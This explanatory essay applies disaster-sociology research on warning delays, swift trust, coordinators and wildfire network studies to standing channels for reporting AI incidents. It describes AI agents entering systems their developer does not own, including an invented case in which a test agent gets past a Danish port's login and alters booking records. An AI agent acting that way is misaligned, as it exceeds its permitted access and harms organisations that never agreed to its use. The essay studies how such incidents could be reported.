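# Information sharing between organisations with no prior contact in emergencies, and standing channels for AI incidents

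## What it takes for one organisation to warn another

In an emergency, one organisation often knows about a danger that another has the power to deal with. For example, a dam operator sees water coming through the embankment, but the town downstream has to order the evacuation. Or a researcher finds a flaw in a program that only its maker can repair. AI agents, programs built on language models that can run code and use websites by themselves, have added a new kind of case. They sometimes enter computers that their developer does not own, and the developer may find out before the owner does.

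Urgent warnings are easiest between organisations that deal with each other every week. They are harder on first contact, when the sender has no working relationship with the recipient. When OpenAI emailed Services Australia in September 2026, it used an address for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day account.

The usual remedy is a standing channel, a route for urgent messages that organisations agree on and staff before they need it. Each end of the route has a contact point, which is the named role, desk or address where an organisation commits to receiving urgent messages. A contact point alone does not make a standing channel, because a company can publish a security address and not check it all weekend.

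### The parties to an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm or unauthorised action. Most of that wording follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose *Name it to tame it* lists four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. "Unauthorised action" extends the definition to cases in which an AI agent enters a computer without permission but damages nothing.

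A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) puts near misses under a separate heading, "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes both harm and "near harm" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). An organisation sending a warning often cannot tell whether it has seen a near miss or an event that caused harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a developer sees the triggering event, such as the theft of a model's weights, but cannot see the harm because it happens outside the developer's systems. A developer that waits to learn whether anyone suffered damage may therefore be waiting for information that only the organisation it should warn has.

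Five parties recur. The developer builds the AI system and usually holds the logs of what it did. The affected organisation is the one whose systems, data or people were involved in the incident, whether or not it knows. A regulator enforces AI law and may receive the reports that the law requires. Legislators sometimes choose another body to receive those reports. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A security agency, such as the Australian Signals Directorate, investigates intrusions into computer networks. A government AI institute has technical knowledge of the models. Australia's opened in early 2026, inside the industry department.

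Sidhu and colleagues note that cloud providers and companies that build products on someone else's model can also hold part of the evidence, and conclude that no single party can see every sign of harm. Warnings can go in either direction. An organisation that finds a strange program on its server may need to question a developer it has never dealt with.

### The steps of a warning

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviews more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. It divides a warning system into three parts: people who detect a hazard, officials who interpret the information and decide whether to warn, and a public that responds. It mostly covers floods, storms and accidents, but much of its account of where warnings stall also applies to a message from one organisation to another. For an AI incident, it helps to divide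 the process into seven steps.

Someone first has to *detect the event*. A developer might notice an odd entry in an agent's log, or an affected organisation might notice a login that none of its staff made. Someone then has to *trace the event to its source*, which means finding out which system caused it and who was running that system.

The sender next has to *find whom to tell*. Mileti and Sorensen treat uncertainty about whom to notify as a separate problem from uncertainty about the danger. This step also includes the hours that managers and lawyers spend deciding whether to warn at all, since nobody looks for a contact until the company has decided to send a warning.

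*Getting through* depends partly on equipment. The 1990 review mentions radios on different frequencies, overloaded telephone lines and missing backups. Between a software company and a stranger, the obstacle is more likely to be a spam filter or a switchboard closed for the night.

The message then has to *be believed* and *be understood*. Mileti and Sorensen's model puts understanding before belief. A person hears a warning, interprets it, decides whether it is true, considers whether it applies to them and then acts, looking for confirmation throughout. Mileti and Sorensen add that people do not always follow this order, and an IT desk has good reason to start with belief, because criminals also send alarming emails about break-ins. To check the message, the desk needs a way to reach the sender that did not come from the message itself.

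The review lists five things a public warning should contain to be understood: the hazard, its location, the time, what to do about it, and who is giving the warning. For an AI incident, these become what the agent did, on which machine, when, what the recipient should now switch off or preserve, and who vouches for the account. A developer's engineers may describe the event using terms like "evaluation run" and "sandbox" (a closed test environment), which would mean little to the people who run the machine.

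Finally, the warning has to *reach someone with authority to act*. The person who opens the email can rarely take a public service offline. Mileti and Sorensen describe two ways this step fails. People may send the information to the wrong person because they have misjudged who is in charge, or nobody may decide because each person thinks the decision is somebody else's.

If each step waits for the one before it, the total delay *T* is a plain sum:

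*T* = *t*(detect) + *t*(trace) + *t*(find) + *t*(get through) + *t*(believe) + *t*(understand) + *t*(reach authority)

The warning is useful to the extent that *T* is shorter than the time the recipient has to prevent or limit damage. The sum is a simplification because steps can overlap or repeat. The true delay is shorter if, for example, the sender looks for a contact while its engineers are still tracing the event. If the recipient asks for clarification, the message goes back through earlier steps, which adds time. If any step never finishes, there is no warning.

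*A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies* (Mileti and Sorensen, 2015), written for the US Army Corps of Engineers, divides warning time into three successive periods: from detection (or the first notice to an emergency manager) to the first warning, from that warning to its receipt, and from receipt to protective action. Counting from detection makes sense for a dam that people are watching. But an AI agent's actions can sit in a log for weeks before anyone reads it, so for AI incidents the count has to start with the event.

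An invented case shows how the delays add up. A developer in California tests an agent by asking it to compare shipping rates. The agent gets past the login page of a Danish port authority's booking server and alters some records. The two organisations have never been in touch. The table gives made-up times in hours for each step, both at first contact and if the two already shared a standing channel.

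| Step | What happens | First contact | Standing channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A reviewer at the developer spots the login in the agent's log | 30 | 30 |
| Trace | Engineers confirm that the test agent made it, and not an intruder using the agent's account | 10 | 10 |
| Find whom to tell | Staff identify the server's owner, look for an address and clear the message with lawyers | 6 | 1 |
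| Get through | The email waits in a general inbox over a weekend | 40 | 0.5 |
| Be believed | The port's IT desk suspects a fraud and tries to verify the sender | 20 | 1 |
| Be understood | The desk works out which records the agent changed | 4 | 2 |
| Reach authority | The head of operations agrees to take the server offline | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **120** | **45.5** |

### What a standing channel can shorten

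In the invented case the channel saves just over three days, all of it in the last five steps. The 2015 guide's checklist for dam operators and emergency managers shows what people can settle beforehand, and most of its items match one of these steps. Knowing the operator's name and telephone number removes the need to find out whom to tell. Backup lines, a procedure for nights and weekends and a deputy for anyone who is away help a message get through. Routine contact and an agreed way of verifying a threat help the recipient believe it.

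Agreed trigger levels give both sides a shared vocabulary for how serious an event is and leave the sender less to argue about before it calls. Mileti and Sorensen recommend assigning the issuing of warnings to named people with the legal authority to do it, and limiting the number of people who must agree. Their advice concerns officials who warn the public, but a company can apply it to whoever answers its emergency line.

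A standing channel can do little to speed up detection. A channel to the port authority does not help a developer that has not read its own logs. If the reviewer in the invented case had taken 60 days to spot the login instead of 30 hours, first contact would have come after 1,530 hours, and the same channel would have cut that time by about 5%.

A channel between organisations helps with tracing only sometimes. When the developer is investigating, it has to do the tracing itself. When the affected organisation finds the intruder first, it can use a line to the developer to ask whether the agent is theirs, and the answer could replace days of forensic work. A channel that carries descriptions of past attacks can also help its users recognise the next one, though this doesn't help with warning anyone about the current one.

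Having a channel also does not make an organisation willing to use it. The 1990 review describes officials who hesitated to warn because they feared legal liability, the consequences of a false alarm or damage to their own reputation. A company has all of these worries when its model has just broken into the server of an organisation it has no prior contact with.

### Sharing, reporting and response

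People use "information sharing" loosely for several activities with different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguishes three of them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

*Information sharing* is a continuing exchange of knowledge about risks. It usually runs in several directions, is largely voluntary, and depends on trust. *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to a government authority that a particular event has met set criteria. It runs one way, and a law or agreement usually requires it. *Incident response* is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, in real time and often with incomplete facts.

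A warning to an affected organisation does not fit neatly into any of the three. Like a report, it follows a particular event, but it goes to the organisation in danger rather than to an authority. It is closest to response, because its purpose is to let the recipient contain the damage. A developer can therefore take part in an industry exchange and file every report the law requires while the port authority remains unaware of the danger.

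The Frontier Model Forum also argues that companies will share less if taking part in voluntary sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. Its argument is reasonable, but its members are the companies that would bear the heavier reporting duties. Its claim in the same brief that requiring organisations to report incidents does not give anyone the capacity to respond to them is harder to dispute.

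### Four forms of channel

The simplest form is a **direct line** between two parties, with a contact point at each end. Rapid7's *Maintaining information sharing balance* (2017), a security company's summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this "team-to-team". Nobody stands between sender and recipient, so a direct line should be the fastest form once it exists. But connecting every pair among *n* organisations takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, which is 4,950 for a hundred organisations and 499,500 for a thousand. An AI agent with internet access could turn up at almost any organisation, and no developer can arrange a line to all of them.

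A **membership exchange** replaces separate lines with a common forum and common rules. The model in computer security is the Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which firms in one sector exchange warnings. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement of this type in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and restricts what recipients may do with the information. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists other possible arrangements for AI, including a dedicated ISAC, government-run forums and public-private hybrids. An exchange can build familiarity among its members before an emergency, but it offers much less to outsiders, such as the port authority in the invented case.

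A **coordinator** is a third party that passes warnings between organisations that do not know each other. National computer emergency response teams often do this, and the guidance that Rapid7 summarises has a matching "team-to-coordinating-team" relationship. With a coordinator, each organisation needs one contact instead of hundreds, and a recipient who has never heard of the developer may still trust the coordinator. However, the coordinator has to receive, believe and understand a warning before passing it to the affected organisation, which then has to do the same, so a slow coordinator delays every warning it handles.

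The fourth form is a **legal duty to report to an authority**. Unlike the other forms, it leaves the sender no choice once an event meets the legal definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets out seven dimensions for legislators to decide on when they create such a duty: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether harm must already have happened, how the authority enforces the duty, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

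What an authority does after receiving a report matters most to the affected organisation. It may only file the report and learn something useful for future rules, or it may act as a coordinator and telephone the port authority. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of governance arrangements, has separate criteria for the existence of an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and formal arrangements to pass incident information between institutions or notify the public. A country could meet the first two criteria without making anyone responsible for calling the port authority.

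## Theories of why strangers coordinate badly in a crisis

Most theories about organisations that meet for the first time in an emergency come from sociologists who studied floods, tornadoes and explosions. In the 1950s, North American researchers noticed that agencies which ran well on their own often worked badly together. Botha (2019), in *Services Not Required*, traces how this observation led to the idea of a public agency whose main job is to coordinate the others. Governments in the United States and Canada created such agencies, but Botha sees no strong evidence that the research caused them to. In 2010, the sociologist Thomas Drabek still saw sophisticated communication within each responding agency and disorder between them. In his handbook chapter *Community Processes*, he calls this problem fragmentation and treats it as especially hard in highly decentralised countries.

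### The responders who are not in the plan

E. L. Quarantelli and Russell Dynes of the Disaster Research Center, founded in 1963, sorted responding groups by whether they do their usual work and whether they do it in their usual structure. Dynes and Aguirre (1976), in *Organizational Adaptation to Crises*, give an example of each combination:

| | Usual tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Existing structure | Established: city police direct traffic around a tornado zone | Extending: a construction company uses its crews and machines to dig through debris during a rescue |
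| New structure | Expanding: Red Cross volunteers run a shelter after a hurricane | Emergent: a city engineer, a county civil defence director, a state highway official and an army engineer form a committee to coordinate the response to a flood |

An emergency plan can easily list the police and the Red Cross, and it might list a construction company if someone thought of it. It can't list a committee that forms only when a flood happens.

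Larger emergencies make this worse. Quarantelli (1988), in *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings*, observes that established organisations can handle an ordinary emergency alone, while a catastrophe draws in all four types of organisation. The contact list in the plan therefore covers the smallest share of responders in the largest disasters. Quarantelli also found that organisations usually plan better for their own activities than for joint ones, partly because police and fire departments guard their independence and people bring everyday rivalries to planning meetings.

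An AI developer that has to explain an intrusion to a foreign port authority fits the "extending" category. Its staff and managers are the same as the day before, but they are doing a job that none of them normally does, for an organisation that is not on any of their contact lists.

Different types of responder also irritate each other when they meet. *Collaborative Crisis Management*, by Bynander, Nohrstedt and colleagues, describes trained rescuers who find officials slow, officials who think rescuers ignore everything beyond the next few hours, and volunteers who discover that nobody wants their help. For *A Study of the Effect of Organizational Communication Cultures on Interorganizational Collaboration*, Pechta (2013) spent four and a half months with the emergency unit of a US city's police department and the local chapter of a relief charity. The police made joint decisions with organisations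 they regarded as part of their own group. They only coordinated with outsiders, which in Pechta's terms means that each side keeps to its own tasks and goals and interacts little with the other. This is a single case study, but it suggests that an organisation can be on the contact list and still be treated as an outsider.

### Why the need to talk rises

In Dynes and Aguirre's more general explanation, organisations can coordinate *by plan*, following schedules and rules set in advance, or *by feedback*, adjusting to one another as new information arrives. Planning suits stable conditions and steep hierarchies, while feedback suits uncertain work and a wide mix of occupations. A disaster brings uncertainty, new tasks and new people, and it tends to reduce differences in rank, so it pushes nearly everyone towards feedback.

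Coordinating by feedback takes a lot of communication, much of it between people of similar rank who would not normally speak. Police and fire departments, which mostly coordinate by plan, tend to turn down unusual tasks and have trouble using volunteers. The work they refuse then falls to other groups, who may not know that anyone refused it.

Dynes and Quarantelli (1977), in *Organizational Communications and Decision Making in Crises*, drew up a long list of propositions about what happens to messages under these conditions, based mainly on the Center's roughly 300 field studies. Several bear directly on warnings:

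- Important information that an organisation gathers while scouting the damage tends to stay inside that organisation.
- The earliest messages tend to understate how bad things are.
- Overloaded dispatchers reject messages that they would normally accept.
- Staff who lack information but expect it soon hesitate to act.

Dynes and Quarantelli also attribute poor communication more to social causes than to technical ones. They drew their propositions from interviews and observation and did not test each one individually, and each assumes that other conditions stay equal. The propositions still apply well to first contact between organisations, where a sender's first account is probably incomplete and an odd message from a stranger is among the easiest for busy staff to reject.

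### Trust without acquaintance

People usually come to trust each other through experience, which takes time. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, asked how temporary groups manage without that experience. They proposed that strangers immediately extend a provisional *swift trust*, based on whatever information they have, because the work can't start otherwise. Much of that information is about roles. For example, a paramedic can work beside a firefighter she has never met because she knows what firefighters train to do.

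According to TheorizeIt (2019), a reference site for theories in information systems research that cites the original chapter, the theory applies to groups that have a limited life, form around a shared and fairly clear goal, and need close coordination to succeed. Roles may be only part of the explanation. *How to create trust quickly* draws seven possible bases of swift trust from earlier research, tests them in a survey of 172 project managers, and finds that they fall into three groups of unequal importance. However, project managers expect to work with strangers, unlike an IT desk that receives an alarming email on a Saturday.

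A first contact about an AI incident only partly meets the conditions for swift trust. The relationship is temporary, and both sides want the damage to stop, though the sender may also want to limit what it admits. The role is the weakest point, because a firefighter arrives with a uniform and an engine, while an email carries a job title that any fraudster could type. The theory also describes people who already know that they belong to the same group, and a port authority that hasn't opened the message doesn't know this yet. Swift trust can therefore help explain whether a recipient believes a warning, but it explains little about whether the warning gets through. A published contact point would help with belief if the recipient can use it to check that the sender holds the role.

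### People who link organisations

A *boundary spanner* is someone with working ties in two organisations and enough knowledge of both to carry messages between them. They know whom to call, can translate one side's jargon for the other and can vouch for a stranger. *Articulation Practices of State-Level Managers* (Brooks, Bodeau and Fedorowicz, 2010) studies emergency managers in US state governments, who stand between federal and local agencies. Because nobody can predict the details of a crisis, these managers have to work out many of the connections as they go. Bynander and colleagues write that researchers have come to see bringing officials and relief groups together as part of the emergency manager's job.

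The drawback is that the link depends on one person. Quarantelli reports that key officials tend to work around the clock until they are exhausted, and that their replacements lack information because nobody wrote it down. Information is also lost, less noticeably, when a liaison officer changes jobs.

Organisations can build some of the boundary spanner's work into procedures. Bynander and colleagues cite a scheme with four elements: merging conflicting accounts of the problem, designing institutions that support cooperation, arranging extra supplies, and agreeing in advance how decisions move to a higher level. A standing channel similarly attaches the link between organisations to a staffed role, so that the link lasts when someone resigns. However, it may lack the personal assurance of someone the recipient already trusts.

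### Reasons to keep quiet

The sender may also not want to send the warning, a possibility the explanations so far leave out. Mileti and Sorensen found that officials hesitated for fear of liability, false alarms and damage to their reputations. Disaster sociology adds reasons specific to dealings between organisations. Quarantelli describes local police who see incoming state police as usurpers, and local welfare agencies who treat outside relief groups as intruders. He also found that responders seldom think about the rules they are breaking during the emergency. Questions of blame, liability and who will pay come afterwards. An organisation that has been through this has reason to say less the next time. Botha notes that when many organisations take part, it is hard to establish where a response went wrong, so each can blame another.

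An organisation that has nothing to be ashamed of may still have to keep information secret. A security agency may be unable to warn others without exposing a source, and a company may have promised a client confidentiality.

A small calculation shows why good intentions may not be enough. Let *W* be what a warning costs the sender in legal claims, publicity and lost secrets. Let *S* be what the sender pays if it stays silent and someone else exposes the incident, and let *p* be the probability of that exposure. A sender that counts only its own costs will warn when

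*pS* > *W*

If there is a one-in-five chance of exposure, speaking up is in the sender's interest only when the loss from getting caught is more than five times the loss from speaking up. The sender does not have to count the harm to the recipient in this comparison unless the law or their own conscience requires it.

A standing channel makes it easier to call, but it changes little in this calculation unless its rules also keep the message confidential, which lowers *W*. Legal protection for those who warn also lowers *W*, and a penalty for concealment raises *S*. A company can also commit to disclosure before it knows what it will have to disclose, as some proposals for AI developers suggest.

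### Counting the links

Even when organisations are willing to share information, the number of connections they need is a problem. Linking every pair among *n* organisations takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 direct lines, while linking each of them to one coordinator takes only *n*.

| Organisations | Direct lines between all pairs | Links to one coordinator | Links to two coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 20 |
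| 100 | 4,950 | 100 | 200 |

Ten organisations need 45 lines to connect every pair directly, which they could maintain with some effort. A hundred organisations need 4,950 lines, 110 times as many, while the links to a central coordinator grow only tenfold, from 10 to 100. If each line needs one 15-minute test call a year, the direct network of 100 takes about 1,240 hours of calls and the coordinator's takes 25. Most pairs will never need to speak, so most of the direct network's test calls are wasted, but nobody can tell in advance which pairs will.

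Routing all contact through one coordinator takes fewer links than connecting every pair directly, but it creates a single point of failure. If the coordinator goes offline, all 4,950 pairs lose touch, whereas a broken direct line cuts off only one. Botha makes this argument against coordinating agencies in general, using the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of *tight coupling*, in which trouble in one part of a system spreads to another in a way that people can't easily stop. If every responder depends on the agency, its mistakes affect all of them.

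Adding a second coordinator is a remedy that requires fairly few links, bringing the total to 200, about 4% of the direct network. If each coordinator is unavailable 5% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, both are unavailable only 0.25% of the time. That figure depends heavily on the failures being unrelated, and two offices in the same city can lose power in the same storm or close for the same holiday.

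### Whether anyone should be in charge

Disaster researchers have argued for decades about how much authority a coordinator should have over organisations that meet in an emergency, from only passing messages to giving orders. *A Critical Examination of the Assumptions Regarding Centralized Coordination* (Groenendaal, Helsloot and Scholtens, 2013) traces the command model to the years after the Second World War, when American civil defence planners borrowed it from the military.

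Its best-known form is the Incident Command System, the standard American structure for running an emergency response. It has common job descriptions, with training for each, and shared terms for equipment. Each person has one supervisor, and the structure grows with the incident. Where several agencies have authority, they can share command.

The case for this system is strong when responders are strangers. Two crews who have never met can join one structure because both already know what each position does and whom it reports to. The system supplies the clear roles that swift trust relies on. Groenendaal and colleagues report two defences of the system. Leonard and Howitt regard it as flexible and robust in practice, and would rather see responders rehearse it than replace it. Moynihan thinks critics overlook that practitioners keep choosing it because someone has to direct resources and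 settle conflicts quickly.

The research behind these claims is thin. Groenendaal and colleagues found only a few studies that support the system's effectiveness, mostly on brushfires, and note that researchers usually study commanders without checking what happened on the ground. When researchers did check, they often found that commanders had only loose control. After a 1995 rail accident at Ais Gill in Britain, the commanders chose one of three ways to get casualties to hospital, but responders went ahead with all three. Moynihan himself concluded that an incident commander's orders work only if the other organisations accept the commander's legitimacy.

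The opposing view is that coordination emerges from the people doing the work. Quarantelli argues that no single group can control the whole response to a community disaster, because the many public and private organisations involved will not all accept its orders. Botha cites the evacuation of lower Manhattan by boat on 11 September 2001. Nobody had planned an operation of that kind or size, and nobody was in overall charge. Boat operators often decided for themselves where to go and how long to keep running, with little direct communication between them.

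Plans may even do harm. Botha draws on the sociologist Lee Clarke, who called some emergency plans "fantasy documents" because they mainly persuade outsiders that an organisation is ready. A list of telephone numbers that nobody has dialled could reassure outsiders in the same way. Quarantelli (1988), in *Disaster Crisis Management*, makes the milder point that good planning does not automatically lead to good management. But Botha concedes that a response which succeeded without a coordinator might have gone better with one, and that nobody has found a reliable way to measure the difference.

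Wolbers, Boersma and Groenewegen (2018), in *Introducing a Fragmentation Perspective on Coordination in Crisis Management*, treat separation between organisations as useful in itself. Over four years they observed 40 emergency exercises in the Netherlands and held 56 interviews with police, fire and medical officials. Commanders worked around procedures, delegated tasks and marked off their own areas of expertise, which let them act in parallel without first agreeing on a common picture of events. However, their quick fixes could create problems that someone had to solve later. Wolbers and colleagues leave open when firm boundaries help and when they hurt.

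In all these successes, everyone involved already knew there was an emergency. The boat operators in New York could see the smoke and the crowds at the waterfront. Groenendaal and colleagues explain coordination without a coordinator by comparing responders to ants, which follow the trails that other ants leave and so never need to exchange messages. An AI agent's break-in leaves its trail in computer logs, and the developer and the affected organisation usually can't read each other's logs. Loosely linked responses work when each organisation can see enough to do its part. When one organisation can see the danger and another has to act, the first needs to warn the second, so the case for working separately is much stronger after the warning has arrived.

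The two camps also disagree less about preparation than their dispute suggests. Dynes, a leading critic of command, recommended joint planning, rehearsals, personal contacts and shared operations centres. A standing channel fits that advice because it establishes how organisations will reach each other without fixing what they will do. The dispute matters more to whether a coordinator should be able to order an affected organisation to shut something down, or only tell it what has happened.

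### Predictions that evidence could test

If the four-part typology explains poor coordination, the share of responding organisations missing from the emergency plan should rise with the size of the emergency. Researchers can check this by comparing the plan's list with the organisations that took part. If the share does not rise, the problem is probably how organisations use the contacts they already have.

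The theory of swift trust predicts that strangers with clear roles will work together about as well as old colleagues. Network studies of wildfires have measured prior familiarity among trained responders who all know the command system. If familiarity still makes a large difference among them, clear roles are not enough. The theory also implies that recipients will act sooner on a warning if they can check the sender's role. If links between organisations depend on boundary spanners, the people who handle contact with other organisations, warnings should slow down when a liaison officer leaves, even if the telephone number stays the same.

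Timestamps could show whether an organisation warned others late because it was reluctant to or because it had trouble getting the warning through. If it could not find or reach the right person, most of the delay should come after it decided to warn. Fear of blame should mostly delay the decision itself, and adding a contact point would barely shorten that delay.

Comparing rehearsed with unrehearsed arrangements would help resolve the dispute over planning. Dynes and Quarantelli propose that a plan influences behaviour more when people practise it often and when many of them take part. If plans mostly provide comfort, organisations that have rehearsed together should do no better than those that haven't. If coordination emerges only where people can see the danger for themselves, improvised networks should pass on warnings of hidden hazards much more slowly than staffed channels. A few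 well-documented cases of strangers spreading such a warning as fast as a staffed channel would be strong evidence against that view.

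## Studies of who talked to whom in real disasters

Wildfires in the American West are a good test of whether clear roles are enough for swift trust. In a large fire, sheriffs, local fire departments and federal foresters work with an incident management team, a travelling group of specialists who run the response and may never have worked in the county before.

### How a network study works

A network study describes a response as a set of people or organisations and the links, or *ties*, between them. Researchers have to decide who belongs in the network and what counts as a tie. A tie might mean one radio call, daily contact during a fire, or an acquaintance from years earlier. The same network can look dense under one definition and sparse under another.

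Most studies use surveys to find the ties, which takes a lot of work if the researchers also want to know who knew whom beforehand. In *Relational Risk Assessment and Management*, Nowell, Steelman and McCaffrey describe how they studied the 2013 fire season in Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington. They had to guess where large fires would start, so they picked 108 counties with towns near national forests. They listed 1,801 positions in county agencies whose holders would probably join a response, and asked those people about their existing relationships. They also surveyed Forest Service staff. By the end of the season, 21 fires met their criteria. They asked each fire's commander and liaison officer who had taken part, checked the names with the county's emergency manager, and surveyed the 885 people on the resulting lists.

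About 39% of the county officials answered the first survey, and 58% of the responders answered the second. Missing answers damage a network study more than an opinion poll because each tie involves two people. If people decide independently whether to reply, a 39% response rate gives researchers both sides' accounts for about 15% of pairs (0.39²) and neither side's for about 37% (0.61²). Following one official from before a fire to after it requires replies to both surveys, which would happen about 23% of the time at these rates. Faas, Velez and colleagues (2019) point out that countless books cover the methods of network research, but they see a gap in the coverage of collecting data in messy real settings.

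Some researchers instead use radio transcripts and telephone records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. But these cover only one system and rarely show whether the people talking found the conversation useful, so researchers usually have to ask the people involved in order to measure communication problems.

Surveys and recordings share a serious weakness for studying first contact. If one organisation should have warned another but never did, the data show no tie between them, just as they would if the two had nothing to tell each other.

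### Strangers in similar jobs

*Communication under Fire* (Nowell and Steelman, 2015) is the study that bears most directly on prior familiarity. Nowell and Steelman collected network data from three large wildfires in places where housing meets forest or scrub, and compared two kinds of connection between responders. *Relational embeddedness* is how well two people knew each other before the fire. *Institutional embeddedness* is a formal affiliation they shared (both worked for local government, for example) or a function they shared (both managed utilities).

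Both kinds of connection influenced who talked to whom during the fire, but familiarity had the stronger effect. People who knew each other beforehand talked more often and reported fewer problems. People with similar jobs also talked more often, but this alone did not make their conversations go better. A summary for practitioners, the Northwest Fire Science Consortium's *Communication Under Fire* (2016), gives the order of the combinations:

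| | Similar role or affiliation | Different role and affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| **Knew each other before the fire** | Fewest problems | In between |
| **Strangers** | Most problems | In between |

The bottom row shows that two strangers in similar jobs understood each other less well than two strangers in different jobs, the opposite of what one would expect.

A small equation makes the pattern easier to see. Let *P* be how problematic a pair's communication is. Let *F* be 1 if the two people knew each other and 0 if they didn't, and let *R* be 1 if they had similar roles and 0 otherwise. (The study measured degrees of familiarity, so this is a simplification.) Then

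*P* = *a* + *bF* + *cR* + *dFR*

Strangers in similar roles had more trouble than strangers in different ones, while acquaintances in similar roles had the least trouble of all. For strangers, *F* is 0, so a shared role changes *P* by *c*, which is therefore positive. For people who knew each other, a shared role changes *P* by *c* + *d*, which must be negative.

Nowell and Steelman suspect that people in similar jobs make assumptions about each other. A responder who hears a familiar job title may assume that the other person sees the situation the same way, and skip explanations they would give an outsider. The Northwest Fire Science Consortium calls this a potential explanation, and there are others. Two people in similar jobs may both think a decision is theirs to make, which gives them more to quarrel about. They may also share harder tasks. Checking what the strangers left unsaid could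 test the assumption theory, but a survey about how the conversation went can't distinguish it from rivalry.

The result weakens the simplest version of swift trust, in which a recognisable role is a good substitute for acquaintance. It also suggests that when a developer's security team calls the security team of an affected organisation, knowing the same job and much of the same jargon may lead each side to assume that the other means the same thing by "contained", so neither asks. However, the firefighters worked together for days on a fire that everyone knew about, so the finding is better evidence about whether people understand each other than about whether an unexpected message gets through.

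Nobody assigned these responders their acquaintances at random, so it is hard to say that familiarity caused the better communication. People who know many colleagues have often worked longer, and experience might help them communicate with anybody. Responders may also stay in touch with people they find easy to deal with. If one person reports both how well they knew a colleague and how well they communicated, a grudge can influence both answers.

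### Knowing someone slightly

Better evidence requires data from before the disaster, which Nowell and Steelman later obtained. In *The weakness of weak ties* (2025), they followed pairs of leaders from before a disaster to after it and compared how much contact each pair had beforehand, how much the leaders expected to gain from it, and how much they did gain.

Pairs who had interacted infrequently did no better than pairs who had never interacted, although leaders expected a little contact to help a lot. Benefits appeared only above a certain amount of contact, and in some cases further contact brought diminishing returns. The relationships that leaders found most problematic were weak ones.

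This complicates the earlier advice to get to know people before the fire season. *The Weakness of Weak Ties* (Nowell and Steelman, 2024), an earlier conference version of the journal article, found that contact beforehand had only a limited effect on how often people communicated during the disaster and a surprisingly negative effect on what they got out of the relationship. The 2015 study had found that people who already knew each other talked more often, so the evidence on frequency is mixed. The journal article's threshold is more plausible than a general harm from meeting people, but it comes from the same researchers, who call for tests in other settings.

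The 2015 and 2025 findings may have a common explanation. A stranger with the same job title and a person you met once at a conference both seem more familiar than they are, so people may rely on an understanding they never built. This reading goes further than either study, but it would explain why complete outsiders sometimes cause less trouble.

The threshold also limits how many useful standing channels a developer can maintain. A 15-minute test call once a year can confirm that a telephone number works and that someone answers, but it probably does little for the relationship. Suppose a developer has 40 hours a year for outside contacts, and a relationship needs two hours a year before it helps. The developer could maintain 20 useful relationships, but if it divided the time equally among 160 organisations, each would get 15 minutes and none of the relationships would help. The best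 choices for the 20 are coordinators, because they can reach the other organisations.

*Choose your collaborators wisely* (2022), a study of wildfire responders in Canada and Sweden, also found that having more collaborators did not in itself make a person more effective. The study mapped both people and tasks to show whether two people who worked together were working on the same problem. Responders did better when they collaborated with others on the same task, or when one person handled two tasks that depended on each other. For example, the route evacuees take depends on which roads the fire engines need, so it helps if the same person deals with both.

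Where the chain of command was unclear, or where responders lacked recent experience or existing relationships, these simple arrangements were not enough, and effectiveness rose only when several people collaborated across several connected tasks. This is hard for strangers, who start with the fewest connections. An emergency manager in Alberta told researchers in this field that response moves at the "speed of trust". Their plain-language article in The Conversation, *Joining forces*, accordingly advises agencies to build trust with those who will share their tasks in an emergency.

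The outcome in that study is less solid than the word "effectiveness" suggests. Its published dataset contains responders' ratings of their own performance, and people who enjoyed working together may rate themselves higher regardless of how well they did.

In the wildfire project in the north-western states, incident management teams rated the response more highly than county agencies did, and more highly than the local agencies that had called the teams in. People who thought one part of the response had gone badly also tended to mark down the others. Nowell and colleagues found so much disagreement among people at the same fire that they questioned whether a network has a single level of performance. A correlation between good relationships and good ratings therefore needs checking against something other than ratings, such as the time an evacuation order went out.

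Telephone records can at least show whom people contacted. *Emergency communications after earthquake reveal social network backbone of important ties* uses the mobile phone records of 91,839 residents of Ya'an in China to study whom they called first after a major earthquake, in what order and how quickly. The researchers treated these contacts as the important ones. Only 26.8% of them had been among the residents' strongest ties in normal times. Many had been weak or dormant ties, and some of those became strong and lasting afterwards.

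This does not necessarily contradict the evidence against weak ties. The Ya'an study measures whom residents turned to, while the wildfire studies measure how well communication went, and people can urgently call someone and still misunderstand them. Residents calling friends and relatives also face a different problem from agencies coordinating a response. The more useful lesson for anyone compiling a contact list is that everyday contact was a poor guide to whom people would need.

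### The person in the plan and the person who does the job

Emergency plans usually name someone to call. Before the 2013 fire season, Faas, Velez and colleagues (2017, *Patterns of preference and practice*) asked local officials whom they would turn to as a *bridger*, a go-between much like a boundary spanner. After the 21 fires of 2013, they asked who had actually filled that role.

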